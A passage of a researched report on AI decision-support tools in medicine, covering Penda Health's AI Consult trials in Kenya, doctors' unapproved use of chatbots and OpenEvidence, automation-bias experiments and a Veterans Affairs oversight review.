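The Veterans hospitals could test whether unaided detection has fallen there too by switching the devices off for a few weeks and comparing the results with those of hospitals that never had them. To compare top-down rollout with doctors' own adoption, they would have to randomise which hospitals required the software and which let each doctor decide. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one would take at least 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group, more than the Polish centres recorded after introducing AI.

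## Decision support at Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has introduced one AI tool to largely the same staff in two ways. In 2024 clinicians had to ask for the tool's advice, and in 2025 Penda rebuilt it to check their work automatically. In the colonoscopy studies, by contrast, the way doctors came to use the software never changed, so nobody could tell how much it mattered.

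### The clinics and their clinical officers

Penda's clinics are open day and night and handle more than 1,000 visits a day, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Clinical officers, who are not doctors, see nearly all the patients. They train for three years, work for a year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, so clinical officers often have nobody more senior to ask.

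Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that in 2019 and 2020 Penda first tried adding decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, staff were following national guidelines over 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%, though Penda was also working on quality in other ways. The decision trees didn't help with the many conditions they left out, whereas a language model can comment on almost any case.

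The new tool, AI Consult, runs on a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The records software sends the model what the clinician has typed, without the patient's name, along with instructions that Penda wrote. The model's reply appears in the record.

### Advice on request, from February 2024

In the first version of AI Consult, the clinician clicked a button and chose a short summary, a longer consultation or a treatment plan. Penda trained its staff to use the tool, but they could ignore the button.

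In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of all 258,106 visits between 1 February and 1 October 2024. Clinicians used the tool in 4% of visits at the start, 47% after eight months, and 22% overall. They chose the short summary most often, in 61% of requests.

Uptake varied widely between clinics. In September 2024, clinicians used the tool in 81% of consultations at Kangemi and 41% at Umoja 2. The logs identified the clinic but not the clinician, so they can't show whether a few clinicians accounted for most of the use.

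Obong'o and colleagues also collected the views of 42 staff at eight clinics, including 26 clinical officers and ten managers. Twenty described the tool as a useful complement to their own decisions, and eight said they learned from it. Thirteen said it saved them from walking to another room to consult a colleague, while nine thought it might lengthen consultations. Seven remembered being sceptical at first or afraid that it would replace them, but these concerns faded with training and help from colleagues.

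Clinicians sometimes didn't use AI Consult for practical reasons. The internet connection failed, or the model suggested drugs that aren't sold in Kenya. It once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Clinicians also skipped it when a case looked familiar, and six said they saved it for complex or unclear cases.

That habit depends on clinicians knowing when they are likely to be wrong. A clinician who confidently mistakes pneumonia for a cold has no reason to click the button. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that advice on request is prone to this kind of overconfidence and recommended that developers look for alternatives.

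### Good advice that changed nothing

Clinicians also often didn't act on the advice they asked for. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the longer type of advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing afterwards. In 362 (a quarter), the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

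The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), and clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of these (58%). Clinicians used the advice to reduce only about 22% of the risks in their original notes. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

This comparison is probably less alarming than it looks. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious of the harmful responses, many were matters of judgement. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by keeping the existing plan, whereas acting on helpful advice means changing it. But in one case a clinician followed the model's advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed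 as a result.

### Automatic checks, from January 2025

The second version of AI Consult needs no request. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, and clicks elsewhere, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns one of three colours:

- Green, a tick, means that the model found no concerns.
- Yellow, a ringing bell, means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
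- Red, a pop-up window, means a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

AI Consult moved from optional to on by default. Clinicians must view its red alerts but can still leave the plan as it is.

According to Korom and colleagues, Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

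Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. A tool that clinicians have to consult would probably not have helped, since Njeri did not doubt the diagnosis. Njeri finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

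### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025 by the 57 clinicians who had the tool and the 49 who did not. For the second group, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

Published accounts of the study report 39,849 visits, but the paper's counts for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. Somebody probably swapped two digits. The difference is too small to affect the results.

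A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, used the written notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards, after a one-month settling-in period.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction from 1 March |
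|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the doctors found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it. Treatment errors included failing to record advice to the patient or a follow-up plan, which helps explain the high rates.

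The random assignment and blind rating make this stronger evidence than most before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts and order entry. But when two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors also saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, typically about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write it down would look worse than one who did both. The tool could therefore reduce the errors found in notes without improving care by as much.

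Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about four in ten answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' views may also be a poor guide to quality here, because those given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones.

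OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. All but one of the paper's 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. OpenAI also advised on developing the tool, according to its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Blind rating limits the influence these interests could have had on the scores, but not on the choice of what to measure or emphasise.

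### Coaching, measurement and pressure

During the first month, the automatic alerts had little effect on what clinicians did. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert in at least one section. It began at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts.

In March Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool and coached others, and managers praised clinics that used it well. Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among colleagues, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the others.

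Korom and colleagues credit the campaign with much of the improvement between the two columns of the table. That is plausible, but Penda was also repairing the software, which in the first month responded slowly and didn't always show red alerts. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, and the reduction in testing errors was no larger in the second period. To separate the effect of coaching from that of the repairs, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians.

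The campaign also made it harder for clinicians to ignore the tool. The software still let them dismiss a red alert, but the dismissal now counted towards a score that management could see. Penda presented this as encouragement, and Korom and colleagues report no penalties, but a low ranking from an employer is a form of pressure. The pressure didn't work on everyone, since the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts in red got worse towards the end.

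Pressure to clear red alerts helps patients only if the alerts are right. The doctors' ratings allow a check:

| Section of the notes | Error rate when the last colour was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Red was a real warning sign for history, diagnosis and treatment, but the colours were uninformative for tests, so a clinician who changed a test order to clear an alert probably gained nothing. The doctors found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, so clinicians who overrode those alerts may often have been right.

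The last column is more worrying because the doctors found an error in a third of the treatments that had ended with a green tick. A clinician who reads the tick as an all-clear could miss those errors, just as the "normal" tag in German breast screening could discourage radiologists from looking closely. No study has tested whether Penda's clinicians checked their work less carefully after seeing a green tick.

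### Did clinicians learn, or learn to satisfy the tool?

Clinicians with AI Consult gradually set off fewer warnings. The model's first response to at least one section was red in 45% of their visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. Among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, the rate stayed between 45% and 50%. Because these first responses came before the clinician could react to them, Korom and colleagues, like OpenAI, regard the fall as evidence that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

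Two other explanations for the fall in alerts don't fit the evidence. Penda adjusted the alert thresholds during the study, but the same software was running silently for the other group, whose alert rate didn't fall. An early alert could also prompt a better history, leading to a better treatment plan and fewer treatment alerts later in the same visit, but the researchers found a similar fall in history alerts alone.

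The possibility that clinicians learned to satisfy the software's checks is harder to rule out. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, so a clinician could avoid one by filling in the boxes. The check also ran when the clinician left a section, so finishing a section before clicking elsewhere could prevent some alerts without any change in care. One user complained that the tool "takes much time because it requires adequate documentation".

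Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the same notes the doctors rated, and the results from one of them, GPT-4.1, fit this explanation. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while the doctors' ratings showed 13% fewer. For history errors, the reductions were 47% and 32%. The researchers suggest that Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, could explain the gap. Clinicians who have spent weeks adjusting their notes to one OpenAI model may write notes that another OpenAI model rates more favorably.

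Some of the improvement must have been more than this, because doctors who knew nothing about the tool also found fewer errors. Some of the required habits, such as measuring a feverish child's oxygen level, are also worthwhile even if the clinician follows them only to avoid a pop-up. The improvement was probably a mixture, but the study can't show the proportions.

It also doesn't show whether the habits would last. To find out, Penda would have to switch the tool off and measure clinicians' unaided work, as the colonoscopy researchers did. Notes alone would be a weak test, since clinicians could keep writing fuller notes without examining patients any better. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two Nigerian clinics, used a better method. On-site doctors examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, without knowing which care plans the AI had influenced,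 and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

### A randomised trial with patients' health as the outcome

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the automatic version made patients better. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family doctors independently judged each reported event without knowing which group the clinician was in, and a third decided if they disagreed. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial.

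Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because clinicians with and without the tool were spread differently across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, for example, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that Michigan Public reports is the adjusted estimate.

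The trial did not prove a benefit or rule one out. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. Their estimate is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Six patients died during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths to the tool.

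The panel rated clinicians' notes higher with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the researchers found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly. Few patients were eligible for those comparisons, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

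Earlier use of the tool could also have made its benefit look smaller. The trial began four days after the quality study ended, with a new random assignment. Many clinicians in the group without AI Consult had probably just spent up to 11 weeks using it, and most had probably had the on-request version in 2024. If they had learned something lasting from it, the two groups would have been more alike than clinicians with and without any experience of the tool.

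### The same staff with less choice

At Penda, clinicians had less choice over time about using the tool, while the employer, the staff and the tool's purpose stayed much the same. This is rare in studies of AI tools in clinics. Most comparisons of voluntary and imposed tools also involve different hospitals and products.

| | On request, 2024 | Automatic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a check | The clinician clicks a button | The clinician leaves a section of the record |
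| How to avoid the advice | Don't click | Leave a yellow bell closed, or acknowledge a red alert and carry on |
| Visits checked | 4%, rising to 47% | Every visit by a clinician who has the tool |
| What clinicians did | Changed something after 38% of the consultations reviewed | Followed 77% of the red alerts reviewed, at least in part |

The two percentages in the last row measure different things, so they don't show that automatic advice is twice as persuasive. The 38% covers all advice, including advice that agreed with the clinician, while the 77% covers only serious warnings. Penda also gave the second version more detailed instructions about Kenyan guidelines and had another year to get staff used to the idea. The coverage figures are a firmer basis for comparison. On-request advice, however good, couldn't help in the half of visits where nobody asked for it.

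Although the tool gave its advice automatically, clinicians in the trial fully followed only 195 of 1,000 red alerts and partly followed another 573. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool. The expert panel rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and thought that clinicians' responses were justified in only 28% of cases. The 28% figure may be too harsh, because the experts judged from the notes and had more time than a clinical officer with patients waiting. Still, clinicians seem to have given too little weight to good warnings more often than they gave too much weight to bad ones.

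Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so Penda set most of the rules for checking the tool's output itself. The clinician makes the final decision, and Penda's quality team reviews safety reports and the left-in-red rate. That rate doesn't distinguish clinicians who never read an alert from those who read it and had good reason to disagree. One clinician said the tool kept showing red for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. If clinicians could record a short reason for leaving an alert in red, Penda could coach those who hadn't read it and use the justified disagreements to correct the software.

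## Chatbots that doctors adopted on their own

Penda chose the language model its clinicians used, wrote the model's instructions and kept logs of how clinicians used it. Many doctors elsewhere use similar software on their own phones, where their employers can't see it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hospital staff began asking it medical questions while hospitals were still deciding what to think of it.

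The share of American physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, according to surveys by the American Medical Association. Most of that use was for help with documents such as discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. The figures include tools that employers supplied, so they don't show how much of the AI doctors chose themselves. Researchers have had to ask staff at particular hospitals to find out what doctors do when their employer supplies no AI tools.

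### Two-thirds of one hospital's doctors

*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of all 70 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who looked after inpatients at a large teaching hospital in Atlanta. Maw and colleagues cite this survey. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, connected one to its records or blocked one on its computers, so these tools count as tolerated on the scale from banned to compulsory.

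Of the 54 who replied, 36 (67%) used AI in their clinical work. People who don't use AI may have been less likely to reply, so the true share is probably lower. If none of the 16 who didn't reply used it, the share would be 51%.

Respondents named the one tool they used most:

| Tool | Users | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 28 | Medical search tool, free to verified American professionals |
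| ChatGPT | 4 | General chatbot, free and paid versions |
| ClinicalKey AI | 2 | Medical search tool, paid subscription |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1 | General chatbot, free and paid versions |
| Google Gemini | 1 | General chatbot, free and paid versions |

Nearly all the users asked the tools miscellaneous questions, such as about rare side effects of drugs, and 31 of the 36 used them to list possible diagnoses or to choose tests and treatments. Most did so no more than a quarter of the time. The survey didn't specify whether that meant a quarter of all patients or of the difficult ones, so a doctor who consults the software about every puzzling case could be counted as using it "rarely".

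The 67% in Atlanta and the 66% in the national survey measure different things, so neither confirms the other. The national figure mostly reflects paperwork, while the Atlanta doctors used AI to help diagnose patients and choose treatments. Employers that buy AI seem to want to save time on records, whereas doctors who pick their own tools mainly want answers to clinical questions. Copying text between a chatbot and the hospital's records is also tedious, which may discourage doctors from using their own tools for paperwork.

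### Free access and marketing

Unlike a plain chatbot, OpenEvidence searches a collection of medical sources before it answers, then writes a reply with references. The sources include journals with which it has agreements, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the company update the tool by adding documents instead of retraining the model, and it gives doctors references they can check.

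Bagla and colleagues think that hospitalists deliberately chose a medical tool over better-known general ones. That is plausible, but ClinicalKey AI is also a medical tool with curated sources, and only two people mainly used it. ClinicalKey AI requires a paid subscription, but price can't be the whole explanation either, because only four people mainly used ChatGPT, which has a free version. The most popular tool by far was both medical and free.

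The survey didn't ask how people had heard of OpenEvidence, which Bagla and colleagues list as an important gap. As far as they know, the product was never formally introduced at the hospital. Colleagues may have recommended it to one another, or the company's marketing, which targets medical professionals, may have reached each of them separately. Researchers studying how doctors adopted tetracycline had the same difficulty separating colleagues' influence from marketing. A survey could start by asking each user who or what first led them to the tool.

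The scale of this adoption is uncertain. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a doctor who had used a medical AI tool of this type. The estimate includes all of these doctors' patients, even those whose care did not involve the tool.

### How many doctors break a rule?

Clinicians who use AI without an employer's help may still have permission to use it. In December 2025 Wolters Kluwer Health surveyed 518 health care professionals, including administrators, about unapproved AI tools. The company sells an AI product for clinical decisions that competes with free tools, so it benefits if hospitals worry about tools they haven't bought.

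According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 17% of respondents had used an unauthorised tool, including 15% of doctors and 19% of administrators. About one in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care. The headline's 57% adds the 17% to the 40% who had come across such tools at work, which is correct only if the two groups don't overlap.

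The 15% is far below the 67% in Atlanta, and doctors' reluctance to admit breaking a rule is only one possible reason. A doctor whose hospital has no policy on OpenEvidence could reasonably answer that using it is not a breach. Many also don't know their organisation's policy, so they can't reliably report whether they have broken it. Healthcare Dive reports that only 29% of care providers in the survey were aware of their organisation's main AI policies, and the company's chief medical officer suspected that some of those were thinking only of rules on AI scribes.

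Care providers who used unapproved tools most often gave speed as the reason (45%). Another 27% said the tool worked better than the approved ones or that there were no approved ones, and just over a quarter were curious or experimenting.

Departments as well as individuals can bypass the rules. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) describes a survey of 250 American health care leaders about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Of these leaders, 72% said their organisations at least occasionally introduced agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells software that controls who can access hospital systems.

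### What Swedish doctors used ChatGPT for

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* looks at doctors' reasons in more detail. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) asked 357 Swedish doctors how AI had changed their work and what would help them. While sorting the written answers, they found that doctors were describing tools nobody had approved, so they restarted the analysis to focus on unapproved use. The doctors mostly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts on their own devices.

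The answers fell into four groups:

- **Clinical work and decisions.** Doctors treated ChatGPT as a colleague who could give a second opinion, particularly on rare diseases and puzzling symptoms. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and got back a list of possible diagnoses.
- **Administrative work.** One doctor gave it complex radiology reports and had it draft letters that patients could understand.
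- **Research and professional development.** Doctors used it to keep up with research in their field.
- **Curiosity.** Some wanted to see what the technology could do, and several had programmed tools of their own.

Some of them also worried about AI's effects on skill. One feared that younger colleagues would rely on AI instead of developing clinical experience, and might eventually be unable to make decisions without it. Researchers have not yet measured whether chatbots have that effect on doctors.

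The survey can't show how common these uses were. It included only doctors who already used AI, it paid each of them about $148, and people interested in technology were probably more likely to respond. It also dates from the winter of 2023–24. Models are now much better, and tools that cite medical sources are widely available, at least in the United States. But doctors' reasons for consulting a chatbot, such as a rare disease or a report that a patient can't follow, have probably changed less.

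The same behaviour had a different legal status in Sweden than in Atlanta. Under European Union rules, software intended for diagnosis or treatment must pass an assessment before clinical use, and ChatGPT had not. Petersson and colleagues therefore regard using it for a diagnosis as unauthorised, whatever the hospital's policy. Whether doctors may use it to tidy up a letter is less clear and depends mainly on their employer.

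### Would a ban work?

Petersson and colleagues doubt that a ban alone would stop doctors from using shadow AI. They argue that the doctor benefits immediately, by getting an answer or finishing a letter sooner, while many of the risks, such as a breach of privacy law, appear later and fall largely on the organisation. Doctors also regard diagnosis and treatment as matters for their own judgement, so a doctor who believes the tool helps a patient may feel justified in ignoring a ban. A ban would not fix the slow or missing official systems that led doctors to use ChatGPT, and it might make them more secretive.

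This argument rests on theories about how professions behave, not on a test of bans. The doctors in the survey kept using AI without approval, so the lack of approval doesn't deter everyone. The survey excluded people who didn't use AI, so it missed anyone who was deterred. In Atlanta, seven of the 18 non-users gave the lack of hospital endorsement or integration as one of their reasons. A ban would therefore probably reduce use without ending it, and the doctors who kept using AI might be those least inclined to ask for advice.

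Petersson and colleagues suggest that hospitals give doctors supervised places to try new tools and tell them clearly which uses are recommended, permitted or forbidden. The second suggestion seems more urgent, since forbidding every use treats simplifying a letter the same as asking for a diagnosis.

### Planted errors in Pakistan

Whether private use is dangerous depends largely on what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

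Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. A randomly chosen half of the doctors were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group was which then marked the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps proposed.

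| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups got the same kind of advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap of about 12 points implies one of about 23 points on the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably had a larger effect on those who read them.

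The doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, as they are with a tool on their own phone, but many still made errors by following its advice. This suggests that choosing to look at advice doesn't make people sceptical of it.

The trial was small and used invented patients. In one group, the AI's advice contained a serious error in half the cases, which is more than a doctor would expect from a good current model. There was no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also included no untrained doctors, so it can't show how much the course helped, though it clearly didn't help enough.

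Sánchez also points out that no study in that review directly tested whether a chatbot's fluent, confident prose worsens automation bias more than a bare score or a mark on an image does.

### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

Medical search tools offer references as a safeguard, so it matters how doctors react to them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a tool that answers questions about skin disease with citations and tested it on 46 doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the tool's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

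On average the tool helped. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one citation backed the tool up:

| When the doctor and the tool disagreed | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
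| Tool wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors had good reason to trust the citations. As judged by a majority of the doctors who rated each question, the tool was right 93% of the time when a citation supported its answer and 66% when none did. But a real source that appeared to support a wrong answer was very persuasive, and doctors abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers after seeing one. Every doctor had committed to an answer before seeing the tool's, but this safeguard, which English radiology networks relied on, did not protect them.

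The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and the study didn't assign supporting citations at random. Doctors who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source. A better test would show doctors the same wrong answers with and without citations.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's suggestions, while specialists did not. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found a sign of over-reliance among doctors using a voice tool that made suggestions while they questioned the patient.

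### Good advice that doctors left out

Doctors can also do worse by ignoring a chatbot. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American generalist doctors wrote management plans for cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI tools. The last arrangement is closer to grassroots adoption than any other in these experiments.

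Doctors' plans were better in both arrangements that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. But some doctors with access never used it, and those who did averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with the chatbot. They often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans, and they scored lower than several AI systems working alone. If they had added everything useful from GPT-5.4's responses, their plans would have been better than both the ones they wrote and the model's own.

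Doctors in both this American study and the trial in Pakistan could not tell good advice from bad as well as they needed to, though the two results seem to conflict. In Pakistan, the researchers made the advice wrong in half the cases, and many doctors accepted the wrong advice. Doctors in the American study used too little of the advice, which was mostly good. The expert panel thought Penda's clinicians also had trouble telling good advice from bad.

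The same study tested the AI systems without doctors. Following a system's advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. These figures reflect specialists' judgments of possible harm, not injuries to patients. The automatic marking was also strict about anything the advice implied but didn't state.

Four medical search tools made fewer potentially severe errors than the general chatbots, which gives some support to the Atlanta doctors' preference. However, the tools that the researchers also tested by hand did worse that way than through the automated connection used for the main test. Although the tests ran at different times, a doctor typing into an app may get somewhat worse results than those in the main test.

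More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up appointment. This is a serious problem for doctors who check a chatbot's answers by reading its references, because references can only confirm what an answer contains. To notice an omission, a doctor has to work out independently what a complete answer would include.

### The Veterans Affairs warning

Some employers now supply a general chatbot and let staff decide how to use it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two that they may use with patients' information, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Each clinician decides whether to use them for diagnosis, for notes or only for non-medical tasks.

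In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned of a potential risk to patients. The VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI tools, and the teams that introduced them had not coordinated with its patient safety centre. Task & Purpose, a military news site, pointed out that the review gave no specific cases of patients at risk.

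The full report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. One of the department's online groups about AI had nearly 11,000 active users over 90 days. Staff also shared prompts, the instructions a user gives a chatbot. One collection held 135, of which 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. Nobody had evaluated the prompts centrally. During the review neither chatbot could search the web, so both could miss recent medical knowledge, but the VA has since turned on web search in Copilot.

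VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with them. The department classed its AI scribe as high-impact, however, which meant testing before launch and human oversight. The VA attached these requirements to the product, although the risk came from how it was used. As a result, none of them applied when a doctor pasted details of a consultation into VA GPT and asked for a note, even though the scribe did much the same job.

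The report's most important finding is probably that the VA had no label for AI-written text, so if a patient came to harm, investigators couldn't look back and see which notes came from a chatbot. They also couldn't measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care. These gaps existed even with approved software on the employer's own systems, and a hospital knows even less about what a doctor does on a private account.

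The inspector general made three recommendations, on overseeing the chat tools, assessing whether they are high-impact, and adding AI risks to existing safety programmes. The VA agreed with the first in principle and accepted the other two. It has since begun work to let staff report AI-related events through its normal safety system.

### Documented harm

There is little published research on patients harmed by a doctor's own use of a chatbot. Bagla and colleagues did not ask whether the chatbots' answers were accurate or whether doctors acted on them. Petersson and colleagues knew of no empirical studies specifically on the benefits and risks of shadow AI. Penda's reviewers could trace an inappropriate antibiotic to a model's advice only because Penda had kept the model's replies.

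In the trials, wrong advice changed doctors' decisions, and it very likely sometimes does so in clinics too. No one knows how often the resulting errors reach patients, or whether better decisions in other cases outweigh them.

### Checking rules that doctors make for themselves

When nobody else knows about the tool, only the doctor can set rules for overseeing its use. Some doctors have sensible habits, such as the Swedish doctor who removed identifying details and another in Sweden who asked ChatGPT questions in English because its answers were better than in Swedish. Removing these details protects a patient only if it is thorough, and an app that records automatically gives the doctor no chance to do it, as an Ontario hospital found with the transcription tool Otter. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Korean psychiatrists thought chatbots better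 suited to work they could review, such as a first outline of educational material, than to independent decisions about patients.

Personal experience is a poor guide to how well such habits work, because doctors can count only the errors they notice. One of the Korean psychiatrists, who paid for ChatGPT, said that its serious errors were "often noticeable", but this impression leaves out any that went unnoticed. Companies also update their models often and may not tell users, so a habit that suited one version may not suit the next.

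Colleagues could correct some of this by comparing notes. The VA's shared prompts are a start, but someone would have to test them. Doctors also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. In an experiment that Bagla and colleagues cite, clinicians judged a hypothetical colleague who relied mainly on AI for decisions to be significantly less competent than one who didn't use it. Describing the AI as a way to check decisions only partly closed the gap. In another study, members of the public thought less of doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI, so doctors have a reason not to tell patients either.

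Professional guidance is mostly advice to individual clinicians to be careful. Bagla and colleagues advise doctors to treat AI answers as a starting point and confirm them in the original source. Maw and colleagues say clinicians must understand a tool's limits and how it influences their decisions, and must follow privacy law and their employer's policy. This is good advice, but following it takes time, and speed was the most common reason care providers gave for using unapproved tools. Doctors who use a chatbot to save time may well skip the checks.

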